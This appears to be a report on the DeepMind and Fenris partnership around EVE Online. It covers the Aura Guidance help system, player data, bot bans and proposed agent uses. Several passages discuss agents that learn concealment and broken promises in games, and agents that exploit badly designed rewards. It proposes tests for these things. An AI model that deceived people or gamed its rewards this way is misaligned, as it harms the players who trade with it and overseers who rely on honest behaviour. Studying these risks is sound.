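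Useful skills can carry over as well. *Stratagem* (2026) tested a way of training models through self-play in games and reports better results in unfamiliar games than an earlier method achieved. Training on several games instead of one also improved scores on competition mathematics. DeepMind hopes for benefits of this kind, but it has no guarantee that an agent's planning skills will carry over without its habits of concealment.

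This risk is therefore small when an existing model only plays in the offline copy of the game, and greater when a model is rewarded for its success in EVE. DeepMind could test this by training two copies of the same model, one rewarded for wealth alone and the other failing any run in which it broke a promise. Giving both models the same honesty tests outside the game, before and after training, would show whether the game had changed them and whether the stricter rule had helped.

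### Studying people who live beside agents

Researchers studying how agents negotiate with people in Frontier would need to know what an agent planned as well as what it did. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues have models record a private intention, make a public promise and then act. The same method would help researchers distinguish an agent that planned to deliver cargo but lost it to pirates from one that never meant to deliver, although the buyer receives nothing in either case.

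Researchers would also need a complete record of who gained and lost. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) describes a simulated town in which 100 agents trade for 26 weeks and a ledger records every transaction, so anyone can trace the money. A similar ledger in Frontier could show whether agents made the whole market richer or only moved wealth from people to themselves.

To measure other effects that would not appear in a ledger, researchers would have to ask players whether they still enjoyed the game, count how many left, and check whether people had become less willing to trust one another. They would need the same data from before the agents arrived, and they should include players who avoid agents, since those players may dislike them most.

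People might trust one another less if agents carried no label. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pilots are agents, and players correctly suspect 80 of them but also suspect 5 per cent of the 9,900 humans, or 495 people. About 86 per cent of the suspects would then be human, and some of them might lose trading partners or be shut out of corporations. Distrust among agents can also do harm. In *Four Bridges*, agents that challenged a warning were twice as likely to enter the death room as agents that accepted it.

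The European Union's AI Act may limit the choice, because it requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Fenris could leave individual agents unlabelled but tell all players that some pilots are agents, let them choose whether to enter the regions where those pilots fly, and identify them when the study ends. This would preserve some of the uncertainty with the players' consent, but those who volunteered would probably be more curious about AI, and more forgiving of it, than other players.

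## What players get from the partnership and what they contribute

So far, the partnership's only product for players is Aura Guidance, the help system for new players. Moufarek and Bolton credit it to the collaboration, although the studio released it on 17 February 2026, eleven weeks before announcing the partnership. Its answers come from advice that experienced players gave to beginners.

### How Aura Guidance answers a question

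Aura Guidance adds a chat window for Aura, the computer voice that introduces newcomers to the game. EVE Online's *EVE Evolved* (2026) explains that the developers, who had worked on medical AI, began by studying Rookie Help, a public chat channel where players and volunteers answer beginners' questions. They analysed 5.8 million messages from January to September 2025 and found about 706,000 genuine questions, the most common of which appeared only 176 times.

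A fixed list of answers would therefore have helped few people. Even if twenty questions had each appeared 176 times, answering all twenty would have covered only 3,520 questions, or half of one per cent of the total. The problem may be somewhat smaller than this suggests, since PC Gamer's *EVE Online rolls out 'AI-powered assistance feature' for new players* notes that the studio seems to have counted questions very narrowly. For example, one answer could cover both "Where do I sell ore?" and "Who buys ore?"

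Players who ask the same question can need different answers. A pilot docked at a station can sell her ore at once, while one at an asteroid belt has to fly somewhere first. Many beginners also don't understand the answers they get. Someone who warns them about "lowsec" has to explain that it means low-security space, where pilots have less protection from attack.

To build its bank of answers, the studio's software picks a question from Rookie Help, checks that it is general enough to help others, and reads the next ten messages to see whether anyone answered it properly. If someone did, the software rewrites both in general terms, removes players' names, links and tags, and stores the pair. The bank held tens of thousands of pairs at launch.

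Suppose a new pilot at an asteroid belt types "where do I put all these rocks?" The system converts her question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for stored questions with similar numbers. It might find "How do I sell ore?" and "What do I do when my hold is full?" A language model then writes a short reply based on their stored answers and on her location, ship, recent deaths and whether she is docked. The reply might tell her to fly to a station and open the market window. If she clicks a window's name in the reply, the game highlights that window on her screen.

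The language model never receives the player's question as written, which makes the system harder to trick, but details can get lost. If the pilot asks whether it is safe to mine while her corporation is at war, the closest stored question may not mention a war, and she may get an answer that fits the stored question but not hers.

When the system finds no close match, it refers the player to Rookie Help, as it often did at launch. It does not give fleet advice, market strategies or information about exploits. Even with these limits, it once described a ship that does not exist, the Albatross. Its answers can also go out of date, as an agent's notes can. For example, the November expansion added a starter region, Exordium, that no one in Rookie Help could have explained in 2025.

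### "Not generative AI"

When the studio, then called CCP Games, released Aura Guidance, executive producer Snorri Árnason said that the system "is not generative AI" and does not produce game content or art (CCP Games, 2026). In August, Moufarek and Bolton wrote that it uses Gemini, a generative model.

The studio's technical post, published on the same day as Árnason's statement, explains most of the contradiction. It describes small language models that compose replies from stored answers, with no "open-ended generation". Árnason probably meant that the system does not make up game content or advice of its own. That is a fair description of the design, but a model that composes sentences is generative AI in the ordinary sense, even when it bases them on stored answers. If the system only copied players' answers, it could have produced the Albatross only if a player had made it up.

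The game's page on the online store Steam lists Aura Guidance under the heading "AI Generated Content Disclosure". The developers describe its output there as "generated knowledge", whereas in February they called it "player-generated knowledge".

The February announcements do not name the supplier of the language models. The models may have been small versions of Gemini from the start, or the studio may have switched to Gemini later. Neither company has publicly explained the difference between the two statements.

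### A trial without a published result

The studio tested Aura Guidance in a randomised trial. When new players created their first character, the game randomly gave them either access to the system or the usual introduction. After a set period, the studio would compare how many players in each group were still playing. The studio promised to shut the system down if it did not improve retention.

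By early December 2026 the studio had not published a result. In August, DeepMind said Aura Guidance had delivered "real player value" but gave no figures. The system's continued use is only weak evidence that it works, because the studio could have extended the trial or kept the system for another reason.

A real effect could be hard to detect because the trial counts everyone who was offered the system, including those who never opened it. Suppose 10 per cent of newcomers normally stay for a month. If one in five uses Aura Guidance, and 15 per cent of those users stay, retention in the whole group rises only to 11 per cent. The studio would need almost 15,000 newcomers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise by the usual statistical standard.

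Retention also doesn't show whether newcomers are meeting other players, which may be what keeps them in the game for years. In *Auf dem EVE Fanfest habe ich verstanden*, Caro quotes Peter Farrell, who leads the studio's community team, as saying that newcomers stay once they have found their people. Farrell also says that all the larger player groups run their own training organisations. A chatbot that answers every question could give beginners less reason to talk to these groups.

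The studio hopes for the opposite. It argues that many people are nervous about asking their first question in a public channel and that Aura can help them work out what to ask. It could test this by counting how many newcomers in each of the same two groups wrote in Rookie Help or joined a player-run corporation.

### What is known about player data

Much of the confusion about player data comes from treating very different kinds of information as one.

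| Kind of data | Example | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | A beginner asks how to sell ore | The studio uses Rookie Help messages for Aura Guidance |
| Behaviour logs | One pilot's jumps, trades and losses, minute by minute | The companies have announced no use by DeepMind |
| Economic data | The average price of minerals in October | The studio publishes monthly reports |

The chat messages are the only confirmed case of an AI system in EVE using players' words. The studio's account of how it built the bank does not mention asking the players who wrote the answers for permission. Although the channel was public, they were helping a beginner and had no reason to expect that an AI system would reuse their advice. The software removes their names, which protects their privacy but also means they get no credit.

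CCP Games described the system as "trained on" players' questions and answers, but its technical post describes a system that looks answers up in a bank. That makes a player's contribution easier to remove, because the studio can delete an entry from the bank, whereas it would be hard to remove the same advice from a model's weights.

People who use Aura Guidance also provide new data. The studio has tools for reviewing past conversations to catch errors, so it must keep at least some conversations. If Gemini writes the replies, details such as a pilot's location and recent deaths pass through a Google model. The companies have not published what Google may do with that information.

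According to press reports, DeepMind would study or train on logs of players' behaviour. The companies' statements don't support those reports, but they don't rule out the use of old records either. Hilmar's assurance about the offline copy only means that agents will not watch or disturb people in the live game. The studio could still load records of last year's trades and battles into a disconnected copy. Neither company has promised not to use player records.

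Any terms on player data would more naturally belong in the separate research agreement, which the companies have not published, than in the deal for Google's minority stake.

The game's licence agreement refers players to a privacy policy. According to an older notice, CCP Games' *EULA & Privacy Policy Update*, the policy covers what personal data the studio collects and why, how it uses the data, how long it keeps it and to whom it discloses it. The purposes and recipients matter most for DeepMind's research, because a policy that allows the studio to analyse play to improve the game does not obviously allow another company to train a general-purpose model on the same records. European data protection law, which also applies in Iceland, lets players ask the studio who has received their personal data.

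Removing names might not make behaviour logs anonymous. Suppose a log shows that an unnamed pilot lost a dreadnought in a certain system at 19:42. Player-run websites publish records of destroyed ships with their pilots' names, so a researcher could identify the pilot and then read the rest of her log, including her trades and the hours she plays.

Figures for the whole economy raise few such problems. According to wilhelm2451's *Friday Bullet Points on Saturday About EVE Online* (2026), the studio's report for October 2026 showed stable mineral prices and a fall of about 10 per cent in the gas that players mined in wormhole space. DeepMind could use figures like these to check whether the economy in its offline copy is realistic, without learning anything about a particular player.

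EVE Frontier is different because anyone can already read its data layer, so DeepMind could study much of what players do there without getting records from Fenris. Players who agreed to play in public view may still object to having their activity used to train AI.

### How players have reacted

Rock Paper Shotgun reported in late May that the partnership had drawn no significant backlash from a community known for being outspoken, at a time when many players reject AI-generated material. The people at Fanfest were hardly typical, though. Caro reports that its 940 participants had spent an average of 7,900 hours in the game. Newcomers, whom Aura Guidance is for, may feel differently.

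Aura Guidance has drawn more specific opinions. In *Upgrading Aura In EVE Online*, a player who blogs as nosygamer (2026) hopes the trial succeeds, partly because it would be "pretty cool" for a fictional AI to become a real one. The blogger worries about the damage from invented answers but finds the risk more acceptable because of the limits on what Aura may discuss. The writer for PC Gamer loathes AI in general but would have liked such a tool as a beginner.

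The opposing view is that asking other players for help is part of the game. In PCGamesN's *Eve Online's new in-game chatbot "is not generative AI"*, the writer would rather ask strangers than the chatbot. This objection applies even if every answer is correct, and a better language model would strengthen it because beginners would need one another even less.

Engadget asked what players would get from the research partnership besides having researchers track their actions, and found the promise of new gameplay vague. A commenter on the Tom's Hardware article feared that an AI trained on EVE would turn out malicious, arguing that people are greedier and more toxic in games than in real life. The experiments with hidden-role games suggest that this worry is reasonable if DeepMind rewards a model for winning, even if the model isn't trained on human play.

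These are the views of a few people who chose to write. Neither company has published a survey of players, and a lack of protest in May does not mean players would accept agents in the live game.

### The rules on bots

EVE players call automated pilots bots, and the studio puts a lot of effort into removing them. In February 2026 it permanently banned more than 4,000 accounts, mainly for selling in-game goods for real money and for unauthorised automation, according to MMOHuts' *EVE Online posts February ban numbers*. The two offences often go together, because a bot can earn ISK, the in-game currency, all night for its owner to sell. EVE Online's *Monthly Ban Report* (2026), the first detailed edition of a regular series, also describes automated systems that create hundreds or thousands of accounts.

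The penalties depend on the type of account. CCP Games said in an older notice, *EVE Security Update*, that it permanently banned free accounts for a first offence. Paying players generally received a three-day suspension for a first offence and a permanent ban for a second. The studio immediately and permanently banned some bots because of how they manipulated the game's software.

Players help by reporting suspected bots, though their accuracy varies widely. In October 2026 one of the ten most active reporters was right 99 per cent of the time, while another sent in 1,103 reports and found 13 bots. As wilhelm2451 points out, much of EVE runs by itself, so it is hard to tell a bot from a player who has left the room while drones fight. Players had reported fewer than half of the accounts banned for botting that month.

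Official agents would complicate this work. Players would report them, and if the agents were unlabeled, the studio would have to dismiss the reports without explaining why. Some players would conclude that the studio was protecting cheats. Labeling the agents would prevent this, but it would also remind players that DeepMind's agents were exempt from a ban that applied to everyone else.

Fenris could make the exemption easier to accept by limiting the agents' hours, keeping them out of the ordinary market or deleting what they earn. Each limit would also make the research less realistic. For example, an agent whose profits are deleted is not really taking part in the economy.

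Fenris has already made one light-hearted exception to the expectation that pilots are human. In September 2026, it had a cow on an Icelandic farm fly a Rorqual, a mining ship, by stepping on buttons in its enclosure (Yeung, 2026, *We've seen Twitch Play Pokémon, now Fenris Creations gives us Cow playing*). Players could fly alongside. They had little reason to complain, because the studio had announced the pilot's identity, planned to stop after four to six hours and had not chosen a serious competitor. A capable agent that stayed for months might also be announced, but it would not meet the other two conditions.

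The research could also help the studio catch bots. Checks for tampered game software would not find a screen-based agent like SIMA 2, so the studio would have to recognise such agents by their behaviour. The offline copy could supply thousands of hours of play known to come from AI, which the studio could compare with human play to improve its detection. The companies have not announced such a project, but it would benefit players without putting any agents in the live game.

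### Companions, adaptive characters and game testing

Moufarek and Bolton suggest that general game-playing agents could become companions, drive characters that adapt to players, and test games during development. The two companies showed each other playable prototypes at a workshop but have not released any of these features in EVE.

Companions have the most evidence behind them, since SIMA 2 already follows instructions and talks to people in other games. In EVE, a companion could go beyond Aura's advice by flying with a new miner and warning her when a pirate arrives. It would need a much longer memory than SIMA 2's to recognise a pirate who attacked her last week. The studio would also have to decide how much the companion may do, since one that hauled her ore while she slept would be a bot.

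Characters that adapt to players are further off. A computer-controlled pirate might learn that a player always escapes through the same gate and wait for her there. This could make fights less repetitive, but players who earn their in-game income by hunting pirates rely on them being predictable, and beginners could lose ships to an enemy that learns faster than they do.

Cost is another obstacle. At the rate of spending in DeepMind's Minecraft run, one agent would cost about $3,400 a month, and a thousand running around the clock would cost $3.4 million, more than half of Fenris's average monthly revenue in 2025. Fenris could reduce the cost by using smaller models and running characters only when players are nearby, but it could not afford an agent like that for every pirate in EVE.

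Automated testing is the most practical of the three uses because it can be done offline, where a mistake harms no player. An agent that plays through the screen could also try each new version of a game without changes to its code. In the World of Warcraft run, GPT-6 Astra came across gaps in the map where it could walk through walls, which is what a tester should find, but it had no image of the walls and did not recognise the gaps as faults. Fenris could measure how useful an agent is by hiding 50 known faults in the offline copy and counting how many the agent reports, along with its false alarms.

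Agents tend to exploit badly designed rewards, which would be useful for testing. Before introducing a rule like the 2012 rule for loyalty points, Fenris could release a few hundred agents into the offline copy, reward them for collecting points and see whether any of them finds a loophole.
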